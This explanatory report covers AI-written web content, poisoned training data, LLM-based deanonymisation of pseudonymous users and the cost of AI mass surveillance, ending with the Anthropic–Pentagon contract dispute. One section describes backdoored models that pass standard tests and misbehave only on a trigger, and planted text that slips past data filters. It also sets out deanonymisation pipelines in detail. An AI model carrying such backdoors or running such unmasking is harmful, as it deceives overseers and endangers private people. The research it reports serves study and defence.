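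AI-written pages can be accurate, as when a dog-walking service uses a model to describe its prices correctly. They can still mislead, because people and models often take agreement between pages as confirmation. Suppose five pages give the same date for an event, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000 if the pages are independent, but one in ten if they all copied the date from one source.

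AI writing makes this kind of dependence more common, because one model can turn a single article into hundreds of pages with different wording. Software that removes exact copies won't catch them. Pages from different models aren't fully independent either, since models tend to make the same mistakes. AI Directory reports that researchers from Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive found AI-written pages to be less diverse in their ideas. A propaganda network with 167 websites relies on the same effect, which can make one invented story look like many reports.

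Finding the same fact on many web pages helps an agent only if the pages got it from separate sources. The agent can look for the earliest source or an official record, but this takes more searches, and many pages don't say where their information came from.

Preferring well-known sites also helps. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other sites link to them and how important those linking sites are. In the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom group of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. But obscure facts often appear only on small sites, so there may be no better source to check them against.

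### Limits for developers and adversaries

Developers can't read all the text they train on, and their filters were not designed to detect deception. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted comments, so the filters barely distinguished between the two. Having a model rewrite the training text removed gibberish and other unnatural planted text but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Testing the finished model may not reveal the problem either. Hu and colleagues' models with backdoors did as well as clean models on standard tests of ability, and almost never misbehaved without the cue that triggers the backdoor.

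Developers have more control over their products than over the web. They can add filters around an agent, make it ask the user before a payment, or keep an agent that reads strangers' pages away from private data. Each measure makes the agent slower or less useful.

An adversary who runs a downloaded model loses the developer's filters against prompt injection and would have to build its own. An adversary who uses a cheap model may get one that is easier to fool, if Gray Swan's results for GPT-5.6 Luna are typical of cheap models.

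People under investigation can also plant text. Someone who suspects that a stalker is reading their posts can mention the wrong city or employer, and a model may repeat the false detail. A stalker's agent may also open a page that the target controls, which exposes the stalker's own files and accounts to prompt injection. If a government fills its national web with praise for itself, a model trained on that text could, judging by the *Nature* study, give officials an overly favourable picture of their own country.

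## How scattered posts are joined into a person's identity

Someone who posts under a pseudonym for ten years may mention a home city in one thread, a job in another and a bad knee in a third. All of it is public, but hardly anyone would read thousands of posts to connect these details. Privacy researchers call this protection practical obscurity. It rests on the assumption that unmasking pseudonymous users takes too much work to do on a large scale. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that this assumption no longer holds.

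Deanonymisation means linking a pseudonymous account or text to a real person. It usually involves first working out what the author is like and then finding a person who fits.

### Why earlier methods needed structured data

A few facts can be enough to identify someone. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of people in the United States, as Lermen and colleagues recount. In a ZIP code with 10,000 residents, for example, most people share their gender and birth date with nobody else, because there are about 58,000 possible combinations across 80 years of births.

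Film ratings can also identify people. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, studied the ratings of 500,000 Netflix subscribers, which the company had released without names. By comparing these ratings with reviews on the Internet Movie Database, they found the records of known users and those users' apparent political preferences. Ratings of obscure films identify people better than ratings of blockbusters, because few people have rated the same three obscure films in the same month.

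Both methods rely on structured data, in which every record has the same fields, such as a film, a rating and a date. Forum posts don't have these fields, so somebody had to read them and note down the facts before the facts could be compared. This kept most pseudonymous users safe unless an investigator had a strong reason to look for them.

### Inferring facts about an author

Language models can do this note-taking, even for facts that the author never stated. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a commenter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 infers that the commenter lives in Melbourne, which is known for this manoeuvre.

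Staab and colleagues gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, location and income. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right 85.5% of the time. It was much better at inferring sex (97.8%) than income (62.5%). The work cost about a hundredth as much as human labelling and took a 240th of the time.

The test scored only attributes that human labellers could infer with reasonable certainty, so it didn't measure how often models invent attributes that the posts don't support. A model may make up an income for someone whose posts give no hint of one, just as many models made up answers to Roig's trap questions.

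In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) let the models decide which facts to look for. Their system, AutoProfiler, uses separate agents to plan the work, fetch a user's posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions. It collected an average of 86 details about each of 250 very active Reddit users. Fewer than 5% of these users had posted an explicit identifier. Most of the details came from remarks that seem harmless, such as a worry about fitting into a small sports car, which hinted at the user's height.

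Accuracy was harder to establish. When names, places and organisations were masked in Twitter posts, 82% to 91% of the details were marked correct, depending on the model and type of user. But for public figures, GPT-4 marked the details from its own knowledge of the person, so it may have missed details that both it and the system got wrong.

A few such details can greatly narrow the search. Suppose an author lives in a city of five million people. Knowing that she is a woman leaves 2.5 million candidates, knowing her age to the year leaves about 30,000, and knowing that she has a job held by one person in a thousand leaves about 30. However, one wrong detail can rule out the right person, and if each detail is 85% likely to be right, all four (city, sex, age and job) would be right only about half the time.

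Du and colleagues tried this second step by hand for the ten Reddit users with the most identifying profiles. LinkedIn's search filters reduced the candidates to fewer than five for each user. For one user, filtering by location, occupation, education and gender left a single profile, and its owner's age and language also fitted. The researchers had no independent record of who the user was, so they couldn't confirm the match.

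### Naming the author with a search agent

Lermen and colleagues automated both steps and tested the result on people whose identities they knew. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames, personal websites and other direct identifiers. An agent then used the summary to search the web for the user.

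The agent named the right person for 226 of 338 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for 86 (the published counts add up to one fewer than 338), so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The researchers ran similar tests on three smaller groups.

| Group | Right | Wrong | No name given | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% |
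| 25 academics on Reddit | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| 36 Reddit users seeking career advice | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |
| 33 interviewed scientists | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% |

The career group was probably harder to identify because many of its members discussed software jobs in general terms, without naming an employer or a project.

The scientists were the only people in these tests who had been promised some anonymity. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, including 125 scientists, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, matched the projects scientists described to published papers and identified 6 of the 24 scientists tested. Lermen and colleagues then tried to identify 33 who had talked about their past research. They had no list of names to check against, so they judged the matches themselves,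 and counted two as wrong because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile.

The nine scientists are 27% of the 33, but only 7% of all 125. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) later went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Most people in the collection seem to have said too little about their work for these methods to identify them, though a person with a distinctive published project was at real risk.

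### Matching accounts in bulk

The agent's results, like a BrowseComp score, depend on the search engine as well as the model. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second method that compares two fixed collections of profiles. In the main test, they started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A stalker who knows a person's name and wants to find their pseudonymous account faces the same problem.

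The method has four stages:

1. Extract: a model summarises each person's posts or LinkedIn page as a short biography.
2. Search: software compares the biographies by meaning and finds the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. Reason: a cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100 or rejects them all, and a stronger model compares the chosen pair more carefully.
4. Calibrate: the attacker ranks the proposed matches by confidence and keeps only those above a threshold.

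The table shows the share of people found (recall) when the threshold allows one match in ten to be wrong, and when it allows only one in a hundred.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

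At 99% precision, the full method found about 445 of the 987 people, with about four errors. The Netflix method found about one. It also used a model to extract facts from the Hacker News posts, but it reduced each person to a checklist of 332 items, such as employers and programming languages. So extraction alone made little difference. Comparing whole biographies was better at finding likely candidates, and reasoning was better at rejecting people who merely looked similar.

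In a different test, Lermen and colleagues split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and tried to match the parts among 10,000 candidates. At 99% precision, extraction and search found 16.0% of the matches, and adding reasoning raised this to 20.3%. Calibration, which in this test meant having a model compare the proposed matches two at a time to rank them by plausibility, nearly doubled that to 38.4%. This ranking requires a large batch of matches, so it doesn't help someone with a single target.

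People are also easier to match when they reveal more. In a third test, the researchers tried to match 9,781 Reddit users across film forums using only their opinions about films. At 90% precision, they found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### Larger pools and missing matches

Matching gets harder as the number of candidates grows, because more people resemble the target by chance. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Without the reasoning stage, it fell from 47.6% to 26.6%. Each tenfold increase in candidates lowers the full method's recall by about nine percentage points. If that continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, though nobody has tested pools that large.

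The results at 99% precision are less stable. The full method found 45.1% of people among 89,000 candidates in the main results, but 33.0% among the same candidates in the runs that varied the pool size. At 99% precision, roughly 450 matches can include only four errors, so one or two high-confidence errors can force a much stricter threshold. It is safer to say that the method finds between a third and a half of these people at very high precision.

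A more serious difficulty is that the person may not be in the pool. Every LinkedIn profile in the test had a matching Hacker News account, but most people with a LinkedIn profile have never posted on Hacker News, so any match for them would be wrong.

To study this, Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 Reddit users with no match to the test with split histories. Precision then depends on three error and success rates and on π, the share of people who have a match:

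precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here TPR is the share of matchable people whom the attacker identifies correctly, and FMR is the share of matchable people whom the attacker matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of unmatchable people whom the attacker matches to anyone. When matches are rare, the FPIR term dominates.

The researchers report that the method, without the final ranking step, would still achieve about 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is much less certain than it looks, because the test included only 5,000 people without a match, too few to measure the low error rate it requires. Among a million people, 100 would have a match, and the method would correctly name nine. To keep 90% precision, it could give a wrong name for only one of the other 999,900. The estimate must come from a threshold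 at which the method made no errors on the 5,000, but that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about six in 10,000. At that rate, the nine correct names would come with about 600 wrong ones.

This problem matters less to someone who has other reasons to believe a match exists, such as a stalker who already knows that an ex-partner posts on a certain forum.

### People who don't want to be found

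Lermen and colleagues knew the right answers because the Hacker News users had all linked their accounts to their real names. But people who do that have little reason to be careful about what they post, and removing their names and links afterwards doesn't make their posts resemble those of someone who has spent years avoiding any mention of an employer. The clean-up also left in universities, local businesses and the names of colleagues, because none of these identifies the author directly. And everyone in the group had a public LinkedIn profile, so there was always a profile for the agent to find.

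All this probably inflates recall, as the researchers acknowledge. Splitting one person's Reddit history in two avoids relying on people who reveal their names, but it has a similar weakness. People behave in much the same way across both halves of one account, but may behave differently on a secret second account.

Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should nevertheless carry over to other users, because a well-calibrated attacker will have low confidence and give no name when a profile contains little information. The career group offers some support for this, since the agent gave no name for 26 of the 36 members and a wrong name for only one.

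In the same study, the agent named the wrong person for 3% of the career group, 7% of the Hacker News users and 20% of the academics. The smaller groups don't have enough people to give exact rates, but the differences suggest that the error rate depends on whom the agent is trying to identify. The agent may also make more errors with people who hide, because if the true author has no public profile, the best match online may be someone with the same job in the same city.

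Precision would be lower for careful users even if the rate of wrong guesses stayed the same. Suppose the agent tried to identify 338 of them, again named the wrong person for 25, but got only 10% right instead of 67%. It would have 34 correct names and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 58%. An adversary can raise the threshold to reduce the errors, but it would be hard to know how far without known answers for similar people.

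### Recognising an author from one text

The methods described so far build a profile from many posts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models can often name the author of a single text without searching the web or choosing from a list.

In one test, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one had ever been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving the model the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

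The model identifies who wrote a comment by drawing on what it learned about the author in training, so it works best on people who have written a lot online. When given a recent Reddit comment, Fable 5.2 named the account behind it 31% of the time. The rate was 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, 13% for those with up to 50 posts and 2% for those with none.

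The result suggests that if an active user posts a single comment from a throwaway account, a model may be able to link it to their main account. That would reveal only a username, but the main account may contain enough details for a search agent to find the user's real name. Desai and colleagues didn't test the two steps together.

An adversary can also tell fairly well which answers to trust. On public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of 25% or more. A model's rating of how familiar a username is also predicts whether it will recognise that person's writing. Among the ICML reviewers, Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none of those by people it rated as unknown.

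Wen and Li measured how much a search adds to this kind of recall. They had a model write 822 fictional interviews, with names removed, based on facts about real people who had taken part in public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. The best agents identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without search, so blocking web access would not have protected those people.

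When a search returned a page naming the right person, the agents identified that person 91% of the time, but even the best agent found such a page for only 53% of the interviews. These figures don't apply to the general population, because Wen and Li chose people with public web pages and based the interviews on those pages.

### Lower cost or greater ability

Lermen and colleagues argue that models threaten pseudonymous users mainly by reducing the cost of identifying them. They say models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but in minutes and for a few dollars. If an investigator paid $45 an hour needed three hours per account, 1,000 accounts would cost $135,000, while an AI agent would cost $1,000 to $4,000. Du and colleagues likewise estimate that AutoProfiler works 120 times as fast as a person and costs a fiftieth as much.

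At $4, almost anyone can afford to try to identify a stranger who annoyed them online. Few people could afford to hire an investigator for this, so the lower price allows more people to investigate and makes more people potential targets.

However, none of these studies tested whether models can do more than skilled people. Lermen and colleagues did not ask investigators to identify the same accounts. Staab and colleagues used human labels as the correct answers, so a model could at best match the labellers.

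Cost alone does not easily explain the results for single texts. Nobody knows the writing of thousands of reviewers and hundreds of Reddit users well enough to name them from one sample, though a researcher may recognise a close colleague's reviewing style. Desai and colleagues had no human comparison either, but it seems very unlikely that any investigator could have named half of the ICML reviewers without looking anything up. Models therefore probably have an ability that investigators lack when identifying people who have written a lot online, but the argument about cost still fits the evidence better for everyone else.

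### Defences and their limits

Organisations that publish interviews or other personal texts usually remove names first. Wen and Li compared removing names with stronger measures on 143 of their interviews, each of which at least one model had traced. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 model set-ups.

| Defence | People identified | Text changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | – |
| Mask names of people, places and so on | 62.0% | 0.42% |
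| Mask names, then paraphrase | 45.9% | 1.50% |
| Remove passages that a trained model flags as identifying | 35.1% | 2.64% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 34.2% | 0.85% |
| Tell the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6% | – |

Masking names did little to prevent identification because the most revealing passages often contain no names. A job description combined with a project and a date can identify one person. After masking, at least one of the 12 set-ups still identified 85% of the people.

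False details worked better, preventing every set-up from identifying the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. But some models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make an interview less useful for research. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model identifies an interview's main topic, keeps the details relevant to it and makes the rest more general.

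The instruction not to identify anyone had the largest average effect, but an adversary who controls the model can leave it out. It is more useful for preventing accidental identification. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes work out who a person is while doing an ordinary task. Even then, the instruction is unreliable. When a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it in 37% of cases, and its answer still described what set the person apart in 58%.

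Developers can train their models to refuse to identify people from their posts. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used it through Anthropic's coding program, but for only 14 when they used it through the API. The model can therefore refuse far more often than it did through the API, at least when asked directly who wrote a text. The bulk method is harder to block because each stage looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking, and Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers could reliably detect it. Neither refusals nor detection would restrain someone who runs an open-weight model.

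Platforms can limit how many posts a visitor may download, detect scrapers and stop offering bulk exports. Du and colleagues also suggest giving users more control over who can see their posting history. These measures protect new posts better than old ones, since copies of many old posts already circulate. For example, Lermen and colleagues took their split Reddit histories from a public archive.

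Users can have a model rewrite their posts to disguise their style. In tests by Desai and colleagues, this reduced the share of Reddit comments that Claude Opus 5.5 could attribute from 16.8% to 10.4%, and the share of private peer reviews from about 41% to 15%. It did little to hide authors whom the model knew very well. The model could attribute 32 of their 34 stories before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Rewriting also leaves the facts in a post unchanged, and the search agent and the bulk method mainly use those facts.

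Deleting old posts may keep an agent from finding them in a search, but it doesn't remove them from archives or from models already trained on them. A new account doesn't help much if its owner keeps discussing the same things, as the matches between Reddit histories a year apart show. The film test suggests it is better to discuss different subjects on each account and mention few personal details on either. That is hard to do in a support group or a professional forum, where personal details are often the reason for posting.

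## What monitoring a whole population would take

Identifying the person behind one account can cost a few dollars. To monitor a whole population, a state has to review what everyone writes and does, and then act on what it finds. People who worry about AI surveillance often argue that states have long had enough data to do this and lacked only the staff to read it.

### The shortage of analysts

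Past surveillance states needed huge numbers of people. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher giving his own views in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), writes that one percent of East Germans served as informants, in addition to the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. That is about 67 files per agent, and the files covered roughly one American in 2,000.

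Computers made it easy to store messages but not to understand them. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers, describes a hypothetical agency that wants to know which of a month's text messages mention a certain dissident. Software can search for the dissident's name, but people can avoid using the name. Catching a phrase like "our friend from the square" used to require people to read the messages, and no agency had enough readers, but a language model can now read them instead.

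It is hard to say how short of analysts intelligence agencies are. New Savanna (2026) reprints an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein's guest recalled that one agency would need eight million analysts to process a year's data. The guest couldn't remember which agency, so the number is only a rough indication of scale.

Staff also limited surveillance by disclosing it. Barak notes that without Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked National Security Agency (NSA) files in 2013, the public might never have learned how far the agency had overreached. AI agents doing the same work might never leak anything or recognise an abuse. A human auditor who follows the news might guess that an official took a taxpayer's name from a list of political opponents, but a model told to audit that one taxpayer can't tell. Barak adds that models can also monitor officials, but officials would have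 to accept that or be forced to.

### Watching every camera

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has estimated the cost of having a model watch 100 million cameras, roughly the number in the United States. The model looks at a frame from each camera every ten seconds, a frame takes up 1,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $0.10:

100 million cameras × 3.15 million frames a year × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens = $31.5 billion a year

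Patel's rounded figure is $30 billion. The table shows how the total changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures | $31.5 billion |
| 70 million cameras | $22 billion |
| The model also writes 20 tokens per frame, at $0.50 per million | $35 billion |
| Input costs $0.30 per million tokens, as with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $95 billion |
| One frame every second | $315 billion |
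| Software discards the 90% of frames in which nothing moves | $3.2 billion |

The number of cameras is plausible. A court brief in support of Anthropic put it at about 70 million in 2018. The price is also realistic, since OpenAI charges $0.10 for GPT-6 Luna's input and token prices have been falling. The ten-second interval is more doubtful, because a person walking at normal speed covers about 14 metres in that time, enough to pass through many cameras' view unseen.

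Computing capacity may be a tighter limit than money. Processing the footage would take 26 quadrillion tokens a month, about eight times what all of Google's products processed in May 2026. No company could supply that at list price, so a state would have to discard most frames before running a model on the rest. It would also need access to the cameras, many of which belong to shops and households and aren't connected to any central system.

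A description such as "man in grey coat enters pharmacy" doesn't identify the man. Following him from camera to camera takes face recognition or number-plate readers, specialised programs that need far less computing than a language model. A state that only wants to track people could therefore spend much less than $30 billion. One that wants to understand what they are doing might need a better model than Luna, which got a quarter of Kelly and colleagues' simple questions wrong on a single try. Misread images were the main cause of errors in that test.

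### Reading every public post

Text is much cheaper. Suppose each of 300 million people writes ten public posts a day and a post averages 50 tokens:

300 million people × 10 posts × 50 tokens × 365 days = 55 trillion tokens a year

Luna could read all of it for $5.5 million a year, and a five-token label for each post would add $2.7 million. Google's products process as many tokens in about half a day as these posts contain in a year. Reading the same posts would take 1.4 million people working full-time at average reading speed, and at $15 an hour their wages would cost $43 billion a year. Ten posts a day is a guess, and probably a high one, but even at ten times that number, the model would cost less than $100 million a year.

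The cost depends more on how the agency designs the job than on the number of posts. Sending a 200-token instruction with every post would cost $22 million, four times as much as reading the posts, but the agency could reduce this by putting many posts into each request. To profile each person instead of labelling separate posts, the agency could group a year's posts by author and have a stronger model read them again. The input would cost about $440 million with GPT-6.2 Astra, still under 2% of the cost of the cameras.

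Collecting the posts is harder. Three billion posts a day is about 35,000 a second, 25 times the rate at which Common Crawl fetched pages in June 2026. Platforms also try to block scrapers. A state that can order its platforms to hand over their data doesn't need to scrape, and may get private messages too.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Monitoring can be inaccurate even when reading the text is cheap. Suppose a state screens 300 million people for 3,000 targets, such as members of a violent group. Its system flags 90% of the targets (its recall) and 1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate).

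The system finds 2,700 of the 3,000 targets and misses 300. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 299,997,000 people, or about three million, so only one flag in 1,112 is correct.

The screening still narrows the search, since a flagged person is 90 times as likely to be a target as someone picked at random. But for half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. To show that a system is that accurate, testers would have to run it on more than 330,000 people outside the group without a false flag. To measure recall, they would also need many known members of the group, whom a state still looking for the group may not have.

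A second check can fix the result if its errors are independent of the first check's. The table assumes each check has the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate.

| Checks passed | Targets left | Innocent people left | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,700 | 3 million | 0.09% |
| Two | 2,430 | 30,000 | 7.5% |
| Three | 2,187 | 300 | 88% |

Three models reading the same posts wouldn't do this well. All three may wrongly flag a novelist researching bombs, or a man who shares a name with a known extremist. If a tenth of the three million false flags had causes like these and survived every check, 300,000 innocent people would still be flagged after three or more rounds, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right.

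Gathering new evidence works better than rereading the old evidence. An investigator can look at travel records, speak to the person or find out that the novelist writes thrillers. At three hours each, checking three million people would occupy 4,500 investigators for a year, three times the number of agents in the Army's Vietnam-era programme. A state that wants correct answers therefore still needs a large staff, though far fewer than the 1.4 million people it would take to read the posts.

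Investigators may also trust the system too much. Just Security warns of automation bias, the tendency to assume a computer's output is correct, and adds that analysts may fear blame for ignoring a true flag more than for acting on a false one. The person flagged could lose an immigration benefit or end up on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge. Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that government secrecy keeps the public and lawmakers from learning when models make such mistakes.

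### When a state doesn't need to be right

The base-rate problem is severe when the targets are rare, as members of a violent group are. Political opinions are usually more common, so a system that fails to find a violent group could still sort a population by politics fairly well. Suppose 30 million of the 300 million people criticise the government, and the system has the same error rates as before. It flags 27 million critics and 2.7 million other people, so 91% of its flags are right.

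Just Security suggests that an analyst might ask such a system who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views, or who is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a government could give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Anyone using such scores to decide who gets a permit or a government job could tolerate errors that would ruin a criminal investigation.

A state that wants to intimidate people may not mind false flags, and it doesn't have to act on all three million. If officers visit a thousand people about their posts and the neighbours hear of it, many others may stop posting. A visit to the wrong person can frighten people more than a visit to a known critic, because it suggests that staying out of politics doesn't keep people safe.

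There is some evidence that people censor themselves without any visits. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Snowden's revelations about the NSA. Reading those articles was legal, and few readers can have had reason to think the agency was interested in them personally.

### Data that governments buy

Much of what a government would want to know about its population is for sale. An app with advertising or tracking software can send out a phone's advertising ID, its location and the time. Brokers collect these records from advertising marketplaces and other tracking systems, then repackage and sell them. Even if the records don't include a name, few people could own a phone that spends every night at one particular house and every weekday at one particular office.

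American agencies that have bought phone locations, browsing data or both include the Defense Department, the IRS, the FBI and Customs and Border Protection, according to Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*. Just Security cites press reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with over 98 million downloads, and that several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day.

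A language model could just about read a database of that size. At 50 tokens a record, reading a day's additions with Luna would cost $500,000, or about $180 million a year. An agency would more likely use ordinary software to pick out the records it wanted and have the model read only those.

Language models have more of an advantage over older tools when records share no name or phone number. Older tools relied on such identifiers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement used one of them, FALCON-SA from the software company Palantir, to link government and commercial records. A language model can also link a free-text report or a pseudonymous post to a person.

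According to Bang and Gallagher, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence concluded in a 2022 report that bought data could reveal people's private behaviour and social connections, and that officials could misuse it "to pry into private lives".

### What states have done so far

A purchase shows that an agency wanted data or a tool, but not that it got anything useful from it. The American purchases are well documented, but the results are mostly secret. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that national security agencies used Claude extensively for work including intelligence analysis, but he gave no measure there of how well it did.

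Some reports of surveillance are disputed. According to Brookings, Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's team was using AI to look for hostile language in staff communications. The agency called the report "categorically false".

Much of the public evidence about China concerns plans and sales pitches. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably from China, whose users used ChatGPT to write sales material and debug code for a program that monitored social media. According to the sales material, the program sent Chinese security services live reports on protests in the West, but a seller has reason to exaggerate such a claim. The program seemed to run on other models, including Meta's open-weight Llama, so banning the accounts wouldn't have stopped it.

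In October 2025 OpenAI described a user, apparently connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a surveillance system. The system would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. A proposal is weaker evidence than a purchase, but it shows what an official might want. That December, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that China was developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion. Such models would reduce the need for translators, on whom police have had to rely when they can't read a minority's language.

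The clearest record of results comes from face recognition in London, not from language models. The Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its cameras scanned more than three million faces, produced ten false alerts and led to 962 arrests. At that rate, scanning 300 million people once would produce about 1,000 false alerts. The figures don't show how many wanted people walked past the cameras unrecognised. Matching a face to a photograph on a chosen list is also a much narrower task than judging from people's writing whether they are dangerous, and an officer can check a match on the spot. No comparable figures exist for systems that make the broader judgement.

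### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over whether a developer may forbid the use of its models for mass surveillance. Anthropic's contract barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26.

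Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but opposed using it to spy on Americans. Amodei wrote that the government can already buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could turn this "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". In Amodei's view, such surveillance is legal only because the law doesn't yet account for what AI can do.

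Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", AP reported. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Breaking Defense (2026) that surveillance laws had already "been run through the democratic process". In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, he said that at some point "you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

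Parnell and Amodei could both be right about the law, because they may have been talking about different things. Astral Codex Ten explains that the government uses "mass domestic surveillance" only for searching its databases of Americans' communications en masse, which it says it doesn't do. The term excludes messages the government picks up while targeting foreigners, and anything it buys. Bang and Gallagher cite a *New York Times* report that Anthropic had agreed to let the NSA use Claude on material collected under the foreign intelligence law, but refused to let the agency use it to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans. If that is accurate, the two sides disagreed specifically about bought data.

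The Pentagon's best argument, which doesn't depend on that definition, is that voters can remove a government but not the board of an AI company. It is therefore reasonable to object when a supplier sets limits that Congress hasn't. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, thought it "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control within the law, but said the lack of clear rules had created distrust. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment thought neither the Pentagon nor a company should write the rules.

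In March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Michael's supporting memorandum cited Anthropic's power to change the model and its refusal to allow all lawful uses. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which he said raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

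The Pentagon still had plenty of other suppliers after the refusal. In May it announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks.

### OpenAI's contract and its critics

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes parts of the contract, which allow use for "all lawful purposes" but forbid "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with a list of existing laws. OpenAI also said it would run the models on its own cloud, with its own filters and with security-cleared staff involved.

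Critics said the limits in OpenAI's contract added little to what the law already required. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten argued that the contract permitted any legal surveillance, including analysing bought data. OpenAI said the limits would hold even if the law later changed, because the contract refers to the laws as they stood at the time. The guest post, whose writers had consulted a national security lawyer, said a court was unlikely to read it that way.

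Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon changed the wording. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the change followed a widespread backlash. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted by TechRadar, said the original had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new kinds of legal surveillance. The new text forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through the use of commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also says that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its models.

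The change addresses the main objection, but its wording is still open to dispute. An agency might say that it gathered Americans' data incidentally, not intentionally. The second clause also states what the department "understands" the limit to mean, which is weaker than a plain prohibition. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, pointed out that "tracking" and "monitoring" could imply watching someone over time. A single query for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight to New York might not count as either.

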